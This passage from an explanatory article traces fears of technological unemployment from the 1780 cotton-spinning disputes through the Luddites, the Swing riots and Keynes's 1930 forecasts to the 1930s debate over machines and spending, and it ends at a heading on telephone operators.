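# Past fears that machines would end work, and why forecasts of job losses so often failed

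## What the fear claims and how a forecast of job losses is made

Technological unemployment is joblessness that arises when machines or methods displace workers faster than those workers find other jobs. The economist John Maynard Keynes made the phrase familiar in 1930, but the worry is much older. In 1780, after disturbances over new cotton-spinning machines, Dorning Rasbotham published a pamphlet in Manchester to calm "the working people in that manufacture", who expected the machines to take their living. People have since had the same worry about power looms, automatic telephone exchanges, factory automation, word processors, spreadsheets, cash machines and artificial intelligence (AI). Those who predicted large, permanent job losses across a whole economy have so far mostly been wrong, though they were right more often about which jobs would go.

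### Three claims in one

Someone who warns that a machine will take people's jobs may mean that it will eliminate particular jobs, hurt the people who hold them, or permanently reduce the number of people in paid work across the economy. These are separate claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

A forecast can be right about job losses in one industry but wrong about lasting unemployment. British farms employed 3.2 million people in 1860 and employ about 380,000 today, according to the economist Daniel Susskind's *Technological Unemployment* (2021). Machinery and imported food both contributed to the decline. A Victorian who predicted the loss of most farm jobs would have been right, but would have been wrong to predict that millions of labourers would be permanently idle, because other industries grew.

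Economists have long accepted that machines hurt some workers but denied that they permanently reduce employment. In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, the economic historians Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) trace this position to James Steuart, who in 1767 expected machines to cause unemployment only if they were introduced very suddenly, and then only temporarily. Knut Wicksell wrote in 1901 that the great inventions had at first reduced some workers "to beggary" and that wages would later rise. But the workers who are displaced may not be the ones who gain later. Mokyr and colleagues point out that the children of displaced handloom weavers could train as engineers or telegraph operators, but this did little to help a weaver who was already fifty.

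Susskind calls technological unemployment "frictional" when enough work exists but displaced people cannot take it up because they lack the skills, live in the wrong place, or find that the work clashes with their idea of who they are. He gives the example of American men who have lost factory jobs and would rather have no work than go into nursing or infant teaching, which women mostly do. The unemployment is "structural" when there would be too little work to go round even without these obstacles. Only the structural kind is a permanent fall in total employment, the number of people in paid work. Susskind adds that a drop in the demand for labour can lead to lower pay or worse conditions instead of fewer jobs, until some people decide that the work on offer is no longer worth having.

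### From tasks to a headline number

A task is one activity within a job, such as typing a letter or reading a scan. A job is the set of tasks one person is paid to do, and statisticians group similar jobs into occupations, such as "typists". Displacement is the loss of a task or a job to a machine. A clerk can lose a task and still keep the job, but economists were slow to build the distinction between tasks and jobs into their models. Susskind describes an older standard approach in which new technology made workers more productive but could not take over part of their work. Dividing jobs into tasks became common only after work by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane in 2003.

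A forecast of job losses usually has four steps. The forecaster first lists the jobs that exist now, normally from official counts of people in each occupation, and then judges which tasks in each occupation the machine can do. Researchers often express this judgement as an exposure score, which measures how many of an occupation's present tasks a technology could do or speed up. The forecaster then estimates how many jobs those tasks amount to and subtracts that number from the present total.

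A forecast of job losses depends heavily on how it converts tasks into jobs, a step most readers don't see. If an occupation has 10,000 clerks who spend 40 per cent of their hours on tasks that a new program can handle, a forecaster who converts hours directly into people will report 4,000 lost jobs. This assumes that employers can combine the remaining hours into 6,000 full jobs, which is hard to do in an office with one clerk. A forecaster who counts an occupation as lost only when a machine can do more than half its work will report no losses, while one who sets the cut-off at 30 per cent will report 10,000. All three forecasts use the same judgement about which tasks the program can handle. An exposure score also counts tasks that a machine merely speeds up, so a worker with a high score may be about to become more useful.

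The method is at least as old as Rasbotham's pamphlet. According to Rasbotham, the cotton workers reasoned that if machines did a quarter of the labour, the people who used to do that quarter would lose their jobs or earn less. Modern forecasters do the same subtraction with far better statistics.

### Jobs equal output divided by output per worker

Behind the subtraction lies an identity, a statement that is true by definition:

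jobs = output ÷ output per worker

Output per worker is one measure of labour productivity. Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 chairs a week, ten each, and a machine lets each worker make twenty. The number of jobs then depends on how many chairs the firm sells.

| Chairs per week | Chairs per worker | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (before the machine) | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 50 |
| 1,500 | 20 | 75 |
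| 2,000 | 20 | 100 |
| 3,000 | 20 | 150 |

A forecaster who reasons "productivity doubles, so half the jobs go" has assumed, often without noticing, that output stays the same, as in the second row. Jobs fall when output grows by a smaller factor than output per worker, and rise when it grows by a larger one. The division is always correct, but the figure for output may be wrong, because it depends heavily on how much more people buy when the price falls (the price elasticity of demand).

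People were already arguing over that figure two centuries ago. Rasbotham, in *Thoughts on the use of machines, in the cotton manufacture*, told the spinners that lower prices would bring in new buyers: "A cheap market will always be full of customers." Thomas Chalmers, a Scottish churchman and political economist, was much less sure, writing in the *Edinburgh Review* in 1820 that cheaper labour could not, as a rule, greatly increase the quantity of work to be done. Angry Bear's *'A Certain Quantity of Labour to be Performed'*, a blog post on the history of the idea, puts the two passages side by side and defends Chalmers as making an estimate about demand, which is a fair reading. Either man could be right, depending on the product and the decade.

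The identity holds for a country as well as for a chair factory, but the effect on jobs can differ. If people buy no more chairs at the lower price, 50 chair-makers lose their jobs, but the buyers have money left over. They may spend it on restaurant meals or haircuts, creating jobs that a forecast covering only chair-making would miss.

### What the forecaster holds still

A forecast of this kind usually keeps four things fixed: output, the content of each job, the list of occupations and the time adoption takes.

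A job changes when a machine takes over part of it. An architect with design software does less drafting and can take on larger and more complicated buildings. A count of lost tasks would include the drafting but not the larger and more complicated work. The change can also hurt the worker, if the remaining tasks need less skill and employers pay less for them.

The list of occupations stays fixed because a forecaster can work only with jobs that already have a name. Mokyr and colleagues remark that nobody in the nineteenth century could have predicted cyber security experts or online-reputation managers. The forecaster can therefore count losses but not new work, meaning job titles and specialities that did not exist before.

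The assumption that forecasters most often leave unstated is how soon machines will replace workers. Showing that a machine can do a task does not establish when employers will buy it, reorganise around it and cut staff. Susskind lists several reasons they may never do so: automation may cost more than it saves, regulation or custom may reserve the task for people, or customers may want a person to do it. The harm to workers also depends largely on how fast an occupation shrinks. Employers can manage most of a thirty-year decline by not replacing people who retire, but if the decline takes three years, they dismiss people in mid-career.

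A forecast that assumes that output and the list of occupations stay fixed tends to predict too large a loss. It doesn't always, because output can also fall. When customers stop buying a product, the people who make it lose their jobs even if no machine could do any of their tasks. An error about timing can make the predicted loss either too large or too small.

Careful people make these assumptions partly because anyone can watch a machine take over a task, whereas the extra demand for other work is harder to see and arises in several different ways (Susskind, 2025, in *The Economics of Work and Technology*). Newspapers report that a workshop has closed, but not that forty firms in other towns have each hired one more person.

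### The lump of labour

Economists call the assumption that an economy has a fixed amount of work to be done the lump-of-labour fallacy. Rasbotham attacked the idea in 1780 but didn't name it. David Schloss, a British investigator of wages, named it in an 1891 article on why working men disliked piece-work, which is payment by the item instead of by the hour. Angry Bear's *As Common as Ditchwater* traces the phrase "lump o' labour" to an 1843 novel, where it means a quantity of effort.

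In *Methods of Industrial Remuneration*, Schloss describes a dockyard workman who made washers with a boring-machine. The man had been turning out about twice as many since going on to piece-work, and he felt guilty because he was "taking away the work of another man". Schloss traced this guilt to a belief in "a certain fixed amount of work to be done", which each man should take care not to use up. In Schloss's account the method of pay had changed, though later writers often retell the story as one about a new machine. Schloss compared holding back effort to giving up machinery. If holding back made work for the unemployed, he argued, then so would replacing steam ploughs with wooden ones, and in the end scratching the ground with bare fingers.

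Schloss also saw that the men had practical reasons. Each unemployed member drew on the union's funds, and a desperate one might agree to work below the union rate. Philip Wicksteed made the related point in *The Common Sense of Political Economy* that each group of workers gains if society is rich in everything except what that group supplies. A washer-maker might therefore be right about his own trade but wrong about the country as a whole.

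The charge of fallacy later spread to the length of the working day, a question that Schloss, who favoured eight hours, had expressly set aside. In *The "Lump-of-Labor" Case Against Work-Sharing*, Walker complains that economists accuse supporters of shorter hours of believing in a fixed amount of work but hardly ever show that they do. He found that three dictionaries of economics agreed on what the fallacy was but gave three different accounts of what was wrong with it. Walker writes as a supporter of shorter hours, but his complaint is reasonable. It applies equally to arguments about machines, because a person can expect fewer jobs without thinking that the amount of work is fixed.

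The phrase is still widely used. In 2026 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in AI companies, published *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, which dismisses the current fear as the old fallacy "with updated branding". Fortune (2026) called this the essay's core argument. The essay argues that human wants have no fixed limit, so when people's needs become cheaper to meet, they find new things to want.

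The amount of work is not fixed, which is a good answer to anyone who simply subtracts the hours machines take over. But it does not prove that enough new jobs will appear. Suppose people do 1,000 hours of work a week, and a machine takes over 300 of them. Cheaper goods and new wants then add 200 hours of new work. Total work has grown by a fifth, to 1,200 hours, but people have only 900 of them. If machines also do half of the new work, people have 800. To get people back to 1,000, the economy must create at least 300 new hours of work, and employers must hire people for 300 of them.

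Susskind made this last condition the centre of a 2017 talk, in which he argued that people who use the phrase commit a fallacy themselves. "Demand for tasks isn't demand for human labor," he said. Satellite navigation makes human drivers better today, but it also makes driverless cars better. He also notes that AT&T had 758,611 employees in 1964, when it was the most valuable American company, while Microsoft had 131,000 when it held that place in 2019. This is weak evidence about total employment, because it leaves out everyone who works for other firms that depend on Microsoft's products. His argument doesn't depend on the comparison, though. New work went to people in the past because they were better or cheaper at it than machines, which need not be true of future machines.

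Reuters' *Policy bazooka could fend off jobless AI world*, a 2026 commentary, accepts that consumers eventually spend their savings elsewhere, which creates jobs there, but warns that governments and central banks may respond too slowly to unemployment in the meantime.

### Five questions for any forecast

A forecaster can be right about one claim and wrong about another, so judging a whole forecast as "right" or "wrong" leaves out most of the useful detail. Five questions help to assess the claims separately.

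1. Which jobs did the forecaster name? "Office work" is too loose to check, while "typists" can be looked up in a census.
2. How many would go? A number of jobs "at risk" is not a number of jobs lost, and many forecasters publish the first and let readers hear the second.
3. By when? Without a date, a forecast can never fail.
4. What would happen to total employment, and what did happen? Population growth alone can raise the number of people in work, so the share of working-age people with jobs is often the better test. The unemployment rate can mislead too, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking.
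5. What became of the workers? An occupation can halve through retirements without a single dismissal. It can also keep its numbers while pay and conditions get worse, which is why Susskind (2025) objects to judging technology by the number of jobs alone. Answering this one means following individuals from one job to the next, and for most of the past two centuries nobody kept the records to do it.

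## Spinners and weavers in the British industrial revolution

The women who spun Britain's yarn by hand were probably the first large group of workers to lose a trade in the industrial revolution, the decades from about 1760 to 1840 when much of British manufacturing moved into factories. Nobody tracked what they did after machines took over the work, and until recently they had received little sympathy or scholarly attention. The men who wove cloth on hand looms lost their trade later and are far better known. Bythell, in *The Handloom Weavers*, remarked that no other group in English working-class history had received more sympathy and less scholarly attention.

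### Hand spinning

Before the machines came, women and children spun wool, cotton and flax on wheels in their own homes. Merchants supplied the fibre and paid by the piece, and the women spun mostly in winter and stopped for the harvest. Spinning probably employed more people than any other work outside farming. The economic historian Benjamin Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, estimates that about 700,000 people did it around 1770, or 8 per cent of the British population. Craig Muldrew suggested a higher share, perhaps 10 per cent of the population of England, and *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), an earlier working paper, gives a figure of up to 20 per cent of women and children.

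The spinning jenny and the water frame came into commercial use around 1770, and better machines followed quickly. According to Nicholas Crafts in *How Does Technological Progress Impact Work?*, spinning 100 pounds of cotton on the best machines took 2,000 hours of labour in 1780, 300 in 1795 and 135 in 1825. Cotton was the easiest fibre to mechanise, so cotton spinners lost their work before spinners of wool and flax did. Crowds broke some of the machines in the 1770s. In 1780, the year of Rasbotham's reassuring pamphlet, another writer proposed taxing the machines because they replaced workers. Schneider thinks this may be the first proposal of its kind.

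Britain kept no unemployment statistics, so Schneider compared what observers wrote about women's work in particular places. Around 1770 the agricultural writer Arthur Young found work for women widely available, and spinning in more than half of the places he described. In the early 1830s a royal commission on the Poor Law, the system under which parishes supported the destitute, asked parishes about women's work. Of the 1,563 that replied, 34 per cent reported little or irregular work for women and 14 per cent reported none. Some mentioned the loss of spinning although the commissioners had not asked about it. Of the places Schneider matched across both sources, more than 40 per cent had spinning around 1770 and none reported it in the 1830s, when half had little or irregular work for women.

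This is good evidence that the work disappeared, but weaker evidence of how much unemployment the machines caused. The parishes were answering an inquiry into poor relief and had reason to stress the lack of work. Farmers in corn-growing districts also needed less labour in these years. The timing is uneven too. Frederick Eden, who surveyed the poor in 1797, found only a handful of places where work was scarce or seasonal, though he covered fewer places than Young. Pay seems to have fallen before the work disappeared. According to an older history, *The Industrial Revolution*, spinners in the eastern counties were earning 4d. (four old pence) a day by the late 1780s, against 7d. or 8d. forty years before. The trade was leaving those counties for other districts, so machines may not be the only cause of the fall in pay.

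Spinning mills replaced only a small part of the lost work. By Schneider's count, less than 1 per cent of the population in 1851 worked in factory jobs that the machines had directly created, and more than half of these workers were men and boys. Mill hands in the 1790s earned about twice what hand spinners had earned, but few of the women who had spun by hand could get to the mills. Humphries and Schneider (2018), in *Stranded spinsters*, point out that the early mills stood beside fast rivers, often in isolated places, and had few jobs for husbands. Mill owners had so much trouble finding workers that many took on parish orphans, while women elsewhere had no work. Much of this was what Susskind calls frictional unemployment, and it lasted for about fifty years.

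How much the families lost depends on what a spinner earned, which historians dispute. Robert Allen, another economic historian, argues that spinners' pay was high enough to make even crude machines worth buying. He assumes that a strong, hardworking woman could spin a pound of yarn a day and earn 8d. Jane Humphries and Schneider collected thousands of records of output and pay, and concluded that spinning was slow, badly paid work and that employers wanted machines partly because they could not supervise women at home. Allen replied in *Spinning their Wheels* (2018) that the records don't show how many hours the women worked, and that many come from charity schemes and spinning schools, whose workers were slower than most. Humphries and Schneider later objected that nobody knows how many spinners were as "sturdy" or "hardworking" as the one in Allen's calculation.

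The two sides disagree about why inventors built the machines but largely agree on the losses. Allen calls the spinners "the first example of mass technological unemployment". He assumes a typical spinner worked 40 per cent of full time and so averaged about 3.2d. a day, close to the figure in the other side's records for the years after 1730. Over a six-day week that comes to about 19d., perhaps a quarter of what a male weaver or labourer earned in 1770. Families on a farm labourer's wage could not easily do without this money, and many turned to the parish for relief.

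### Hand-loom weaving

Weavers benefited greatly from cheap yarn at first. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, treats a weaver's weekly income as the price of a piece of cloth, minus the cost of the yarn and the merchant's costs and profit, multiplied by the number of pieces he wove. A good weaver made about two 29-yard pieces a week. Machine spinning cut the cost of yarn, which made cloth cheaper, and people in Britain and abroad bought much more of it. The extra cloth still had to be woven by hand, so merchants bid up weavers' pay.

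*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) reports that Britain had about 37,000 hand-loom weavers in 1780 and 240,000 in 1820, and that their weekly pay rose from 75d. in 1770 to a peak of 276d. in 1805. Prices rose sharply during the wars with France, so weavers' purchasing power grew less than their pay, but at the peak a weaver earned two or three times as much as a labourer.

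Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman with no knowledge of machinery, built a power loom in the mid-1780s and spent about £30,000 trying to make it profitable, without success. William Horrocks of Stockport patented the first commercially successful design in 1803, but it was still slow, passing the shuttle across the cloth about 35 times a minute, averaged over the working day, compared with 65 for a good hand weaver. It could compete because mill owners ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day and employed women, whom they paid less than the male hand weavers. A new machine for stiffening the yarn before weaving also let one woman with an assistant mind two looms.

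Allen argues that manufacturers adopted the power loom because hand weavers were highly paid. He calculated the profits of a model mill at the prices of 1800 to 1814 and found that Horrocks's loom just about covered its costs. If hand weavers had earned only a labourer's wage, cloth would have been cheaper, and a power loom would have needed to run at about 64 passes a minute to pay, a speed he dates to 1822. The result depends on how accurately he reconstructed the costs, but events in Ireland support it. Power looms could weave linen with small changes, yet Ulster manufacturers still had it woven by hand in the 1840s, when a weaver there cost a shilling a day. They bought power looms in the 1850s, after famine and emigration had made labour scarce and wages had risen.

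As power looms in England grew faster, the price of cloth fell and hand-loom weavers earned less. Their weekly pay was back down to 75d. by 1830. Their numbers fell later, to 43,000 in 1850. The trade was at its largest in 1820, so a count of weavers that year would have shown no sign that they were in trouble. By the middle of the century, a building labourer in Lancashire earned three or four times as much as a hand-loom weaver.

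Some of this distress came too early for the power loom to explain it. Spartacus Educational's *Handloom Weavers* records that more than 130,000 people signed a petition for a minimum wage in 1807. About 10,000 weavers joined a strike in 1813, which ended with the strikers in gaol and the state giving up wage regulation. The power loom was then "still in its infancy", as *The Industrial Revolution* notes. Wartime interruptions to trade and the large number of new weavers are more likely causes of the early falls in pay.

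A warning in 1785 that Cartwright's loom would ruin the weavers would have been right, but some thirty-five or forty years early. A boy who ignored it and took up weaving would have earned good money for two decades, but he would have been middle-aged, with no other skill, when pay for weaving collapsed.

### What the Luddites wanted

In March 1811 troops in Nottingham broke up a crowd demanding more work and better wages, according to Richard Conniff, quoted in Mind Matters (2019). Over the next five years, bands of workers who claimed to follow a mythical leader, Ned Ludd, broke machines in several textile districts. "Luddite" has since become a word for anyone who dislikes new technology, but the original Luddites had narrower demands, which varied by trade.

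The framework-knitters of Nottinghamshire and the neighbouring counties broke stocking frames, machines their own trade had used for two centuries. William Lee invented the frame in 1589, and in a much-repeated story Elizabeth I refused him a patent because it would take work from her subjects who knitted by hand. The story comes from accounts written after her death, so it is poor evidence of her reasons. By 1811 the knitters depended on the frame for their living, and they objected to how some employers used it. They wanted employers to restore the customary piece rates, stop hiring people who had not served an apprenticeship, and stop making "cut-ups", cheap stockings sewn from wide sheets of knitted cloth, which soon fell apart and gave the trade a bad name. The frame-breakers often spared the frames of employers who paid the agreed rates.

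In Yorkshire the croppers, well-paid men who raised and sheared the surface of woollen cloth, feared replacement. They first asked Parliament to enforce old laws on apprenticeship and against gig mills, but Parliament repealed laws they relied on. They then attacked gig mills and shearing frames, which finished cloth with far fewer men. In Lancashire and Cheshire, crowds attacked early power looms in 1812, when food was very expensive.

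Little of this was a forecast of general unemployment. The knitters made demands like those of a trade union, which did not depend on any view about the future of work. The croppers did make a prediction, but about their own trade, and it came true within a generation. Parliament responded in 1812 by making frame-breaking punishable by death. Economists first seriously considered the idea that machinery might harm workers as a class in 1821, when David Ricardo added a chapter on it to his *Principles*.

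### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The farm labourers who rioted in 1830 had already lost work to machines. Threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks, had provided up to half of their winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, and farmers bought many more of them after 1810, as they became cheaper and more reliable. A horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much, and a water-powered one about ten times. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to riot, and the unrest spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 incidents of arson, machine-breaking and other violence. People called them the Swing riots, after the "Captain Swing" whose name appeared on threatening letters.

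Bad harvests, low poor relief and the enclosure of common land had also made labourers poorer, and historians long disagreed about how much the machines contributed to the riots. To measure this, Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, compared 9,674 parishes. They located threshing machines using advertisements in 60 regional newspapers, such as notices of farms for sale, and official surveys of agriculture. Riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 per cent of those without one.

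That comparison alone can't show that machines caused riots. For example, farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early machines were profitable only for threshing wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil, for reasons unrelated to the labourers' mood, and about half as many riots. Before 1830 the two kinds of parish had been equally peaceful. This is strong evidence that the machines were one cause of the unrest.

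The size of the effect is less certain. The soil method gives more than six extra riots for each recorded machine, while the plain comparison gives about 0.4. The higher figure should not be taken literally, because the newspapers missed most machines, so each recorded machine represents several unrecorded ones. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those had ever had one advertised.

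Caprettini and Voth also report winter unemployment of 7.6 per cent where machines had spread and 5.5 per cent elsewhere. Their summary data put average winter unemployment at 12.8 per cent, so the two figures probably measure how much unemployment rose between summer and winter. On either reading, the machines raised winter unemployment. The link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in the half of parishes nearer to manufacturing towns, perhaps because labourers there could leave for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the commons and labourers had no cow or sheep to fall back on. Caprettini and Voth call these last two results suggestive, since the soil method doesn't work on the smaller samples.

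### Total employment and average pay

Despite these losses, the cotton industry as a whole kept adding workers. It employed 34,000 people in 1761, 242,000 in 1801, 427,000 in 1831 and 446,000 in 1861. Crafts's growth rates illustrate the identity from the previous section, that employment growth roughly equals the growth of output minus the growth of output per worker.

| Cotton textiles, growth per year | Output | Output per worker | Employment |
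|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 7.3% | 2.3% | 5.0% |
| 1800–1830 | 5.3% | 3.4% | 1.9% |
| 1830–1860 | 5.0% | 4.9% | 0.1% |

Rasbotham was right that cheap cotton would find customers, many of them overseas. But job growth nearly stopped once output per worker was rising as fast as sales. The economist James Bessen has since explained this pattern by changes in the demand for cloth. Many of those who had lost work, such as wool spinners in Suffolk villages, also lived too far from the new jobs in places like Manchester to benefit from them.

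Across the economy, the total amount of labour grew by 0.9 per cent a year from 1770 to 1800 and by 1.3 per cent a year from 1800 to 1860, roughly as fast as the population. One reason is that the machines reached only part of the economy. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together accounted for only 13.4 per cent of employment. New kinds of work also appeared. The number of lower-middle-class families rose from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846, or from 8.6 to 15.4 per cent of all families. These totals are a poor guide to women's work, however, because few women had a formal occupation that could be counted.

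Pay is more contentious than employment. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage, meaning pay adjusted for the cost of living, rose by only 12 per cent. He named the gap after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. Over the next sixty years output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Allen argues that new technology made investment in machinery and mills more profitable, so a growing share of income went to the owners, who saved and invested much of it. Once the country had built up enough capital for the new technology, wages began to rise along with output. He held the same view in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (2021), which describes the average real wage as flat from 1770 to 1840.

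Crafts redid the comparison with newer estimates of output. The table uses 100 for the level in 1770.

| | 1770 | 1790 | 1820 | 1830 | 1840 | 1850 | 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 100.0 | 104.2 | 115.9 | 124.7 | 143.9 | 154.3 | 164.1 |
| Pay, adjusted for the cost of living | 100.0 | 109.3 | 111.6 | 114.3 | 127.1 | 148.9 | 154.7 |
| Pay, adjusted for the price of what workers produced | 100.0 | 97.6 | 112.2 | 124.3 | 139.8 | 165.3 | 167.1 |

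The middle row still shows the pause, with pay rising by about 2 per cent between 1790 and 1820, but output per worker was growing slowly too. Between 1770 and 1840, output per worker rose about 1.6 times as much as pay, a much smaller gap than Allen's. The last row matters for how employers and workers divided the proceeds. Cotton goods and other manufactures fell in price, but workers spent much of their money on food, so their pay could keep up with the value of what they made and still buy little more. On these figures, labour's share of national income hardly fell, and profits grew at the expense of landowners' rents. Crafts concludes that the period is a poor example of machines enriching owners at workers' expense.

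Other estimates of wage growth are higher still. Gregory Clark has real earnings rising by 46.5 per cent between 1780 and 1840, and Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf by 35 per cent, although neither Allen nor Crafts thinks these series are better than the one they use. Wages might also have fallen without the machines. The British population was growing by more than 1 per cent a year, and Crafts estimates that under the conditions of earlier centuries this growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820. Poor harvests, war and tariffs on imported grain also kept food expensive. It seems fair to say that average living standards rose very little for at least a generation, and that machines were only one of the reasons.

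An average wage also hides differences between trades, because it combines builders' labourers, whose real earnings rose steadily, with weavers, whose earnings collapsed. It measures the pay of people in work, so it largely leaves out women who lost their spinning work and the income their families lost as a result. It also doesn't account for conditions in the large towns where the better-paid jobs were. In the 1810s life expectancy at birth was about 32 years in large towns and 43 in the countryside.

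### Whose fears came true

The spinners and their defenders were right about what machines would do to their trade. The harm began in the 1780s, and parishes were still reporting it in the 1830s, after most of the women who first suffered it had died. Hand-loom weavers' pay fell for perhaps thirty years before most of them were gone from the trade. Threshers lost work again every winter, and men who lived too far from a town to leave suffered most. In each case, the workers who could see the machine judged its effect on them better than the people who told them not to worry.

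Men as a whole did not run out of work, and from the 1840s their pay rose with output. But Allen, Humphries and Schneider all partly attribute the rise of families with a single male earner to the end of hand spinning, which left wives dependent on husbands whose wages were too low to support a household. Other scholars think many women chose to give up paid work for the home. Schneider believes the loss of spinning is probably an important reason why women's paid employment in Britain did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s.

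## Telephone operators and the unemployment debate of the 1920s and 1930s

In October 1930, as the world slid into depression, Keynes (1930) warned British readers in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* of "a new disease", technological unemployment, which came from saving labour faster than people found new uses for it. Küsters and Schneider (2025), in *What is Technological Unemployment*, traced the term to a February 1928 magazine article by the American economist Sumner Slichter. Writing twenty months before the stock market crash, Slichter believed that booms and slumps were coming under control, and expected technological unemployment to be "with us permanently".

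Keynes disagreed that the unemployment would be permanent. He called it "a temporary phase of maladjustment", the growing pains of an economy changing too quickly. He noted that American factories had raised output per head by 40 per cent between 1919 and 1925. Skidelsky (2012) points out in *Labour's Paradise Lost* that Keynes distinguished this kind of unemployment from the kind that slumps cause, which he dealt with in his *General Theory* of 1936. Unusually, he considered the first kind temporary mainly because he expected people to become rich enough to want less work, rather than because he expected new jobs to replace the old ones.

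### Keynes's two forecasts for 2030

Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years, which requires growth of 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. His second forecast, about work, was less precise. He divided human needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which they feel only because they want to be ahead of their neighbours. He thought people might soon satisfy the absolute needs and turn their energies to other things. Most would still want a little work to be content, so society would share out the remaining work, perhaps in "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week".

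Keynes's first forecast has been largely accurate. Output per person is now between four and five times its 1930 level in Britain, and six or seven times in the United States. Keynes wrote that the struggle for subsistence might be over within a century, assuming no important wars and no important increase in population. There were important wars and the population grew substantially, but incomes still reached the range he forecast.

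Keynes's second prediction was a 15-hour working week by 2030. Hours have fallen since he wrote, but nobody expects them to fall that far by then. Full-time workers in Britain worked nearly 60 hours a week in 1870 and about 47 around 1930. They now work about 37, and the average for all workers, including part-timers, is about 32.

Küsters and Schneider largely agree, and add that consumers' wants have not been satisfied as Keynes expected. He conceded that the wish to outdo other people might have no limit, but he gave less thought to things nobody could buy in 1930, such as a hip replacement or a cheap flight to Spain, which people want whether or not their neighbours have them. His forecast of working hours depended on people ceasing to want more, whereas his forecast of income required only continued growth. People also took much of their extra leisure by starting work later in life,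 taking paid holidays and living for years in retirement, which figures for weekly hours don't include.

It was also hard for both forecasts to come true together. For a worker to earn four times as much in 15 hours as in 47, output per hour must rise more than twelvefold. In Britain it has risen perhaps six- or sevenfold. With that increase, and the same share of people in work, a fifteen-hour week would give the British about twice their 1930 income. Most people have preferred to work longer for more money, or have needed to, since average income is a poor guide to whether a cleaner can afford to work two days a week.

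Keynes wrote of sharing "what work there is still to be done", which comes close to the idea of a fixed amount of work that Schloss had attacked forty years earlier. But Keynes thought running out of work would be good news.

### Machines or too little spending

A statement in *Unemployment in the United States* blamed new machinery for the loss of 585,000 manufacturing jobs. According to the statement, output per factory worker rose 11 per cent in the twenty years to 1919 and 52 per cent in the next ten. If so, factories had to sell 52 per cent more goods in 1929 than in 1919 to keep the same number of workers. The statement acknowledged that service industries were hiring, but not nearly enough. President Franklin Roosevelt and many of his officials later believed that new techniques were adding to unemployment.

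Many economists thought machines could cause unemployment only for a short time. In 1931, Paul Douglas and Aaron Director revived an old argument that displaced workers may need time to move to other industries, but there cannot be too many workers in general, just as there cannot be too many goods in general.

EconoSpeak's *The 'Technology' Trap* (2014), a blog post, reprints parts of a 1942 article in which the economist Hans Neisser found little merit in this argument. He cited John Stuart Mill's remark that "demand for commodities is not demand for labor". Mill believed wages were paid from a fund of capital, so spending on goods did not by itself create jobs. Susskind reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason when he argues that demand for tasks isn't demand for human labour. Neisser had more respect for a third group of economists, who claimed only that unemployment would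 disappear once every price, wage and piece of equipment had fully adjusted. This is a weaker claim, because full adjustment could take a very long time, and Neisser doubted that even this always held.

But Neisser also believed that the public "vastly exaggerates" how much unemployment machines had caused. He thought machines could cause unemployment in theory but rarely did so on a large scale, because other forces were creating jobs at the same time. For the same reason, he objected to people on either side who cited the current unemployment rate as proof, comparing them to someone who doubts the law of gravity because so few people are falling towards the centre of the earth.

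Federal researchers had trouble counting the people who had lost their jobs to machines. In December 1936 the Works Progress Administration, which gave public jobs to the unemployed, began a study of new industrial methods. Its staff surveyed more than 700 factories and collected the work histories of more than 20,000 people. Irving Kaplan, the associate director, declined to separate the "technologically unemployed" from other unemployed people. He explained why in the agency's paper *The Research Program of the National Research Project* (1937). His example was a coal mine that installs a loading machine and no longer needs some of the men who loaded by hand. If the mine would otherwise have closed, the machine may have saved the jobs of the men who stayed. It may also have eliminated jobs at a rival mine that didn't buy one.

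Even if everyone agreed on which men a machine had displaced, it would soon be hard to count how many were unemployed because of it. Kaplan imagined nine displaced men. Their company keeps two, but gives one of them the job of another man, whom it lays off. Two find work elsewhere, one opens a grocery, one peddles shoelaces, one falls ill and one goes on holiday. Only the ninth is plainly out of work because of the machine, and the count leaves out the man who lost his job to one of the nine.

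Kaplan preferred to ask how much total output would grow once each unit needed less labour. He wrote that unemployment rises when output grows too slowly to make up for the labour saved and to employ new jobseekers. This is the identity that jobs equal output divided by output per worker, with an allowance for a growing workforce. People who blamed machines for unemployment were looking at output per worker, while those who blamed a lack of spending were looking at total output.

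Between 1929 and 1933, those who blamed the slump rather than machines had much the better case. American output fell by more than a quarter, which would have destroyed millions of jobs even without new machines. The case was less clear during the recovery. By 1937 output was back above its 1929 level, but unemployment was still far higher because each worker produced more and more people wanted jobs. Higher productivity doesn't explain, however, why output failed to grow further.

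Unemployment fell from about a quarter of the workforce in 1933 to under 2 per cent in 1944, during the Second World War, even though factories had become more mechanised. Millions of men were in the armed forces, which made the labour market unusual, but huge government spending had clearly created jobs for workers whom many people had thought machines had made redundant.

According to the historian Gregory Woirol, whom EconoSpeak quotes, the economists who worked on the question had agreed by the late 1940s, on Keynesian grounds, that nothing in the economy guaranteed new jobs for displaced workers. Their colleagues largely stopped worrying anyway, because there was full employment and governments now expected to be able to maintain it. By the early 1950s the profession was as confident as it had been in the late 1920s. The public debate returned within a decade, under the name of automation.

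### How the dial replaced the operator

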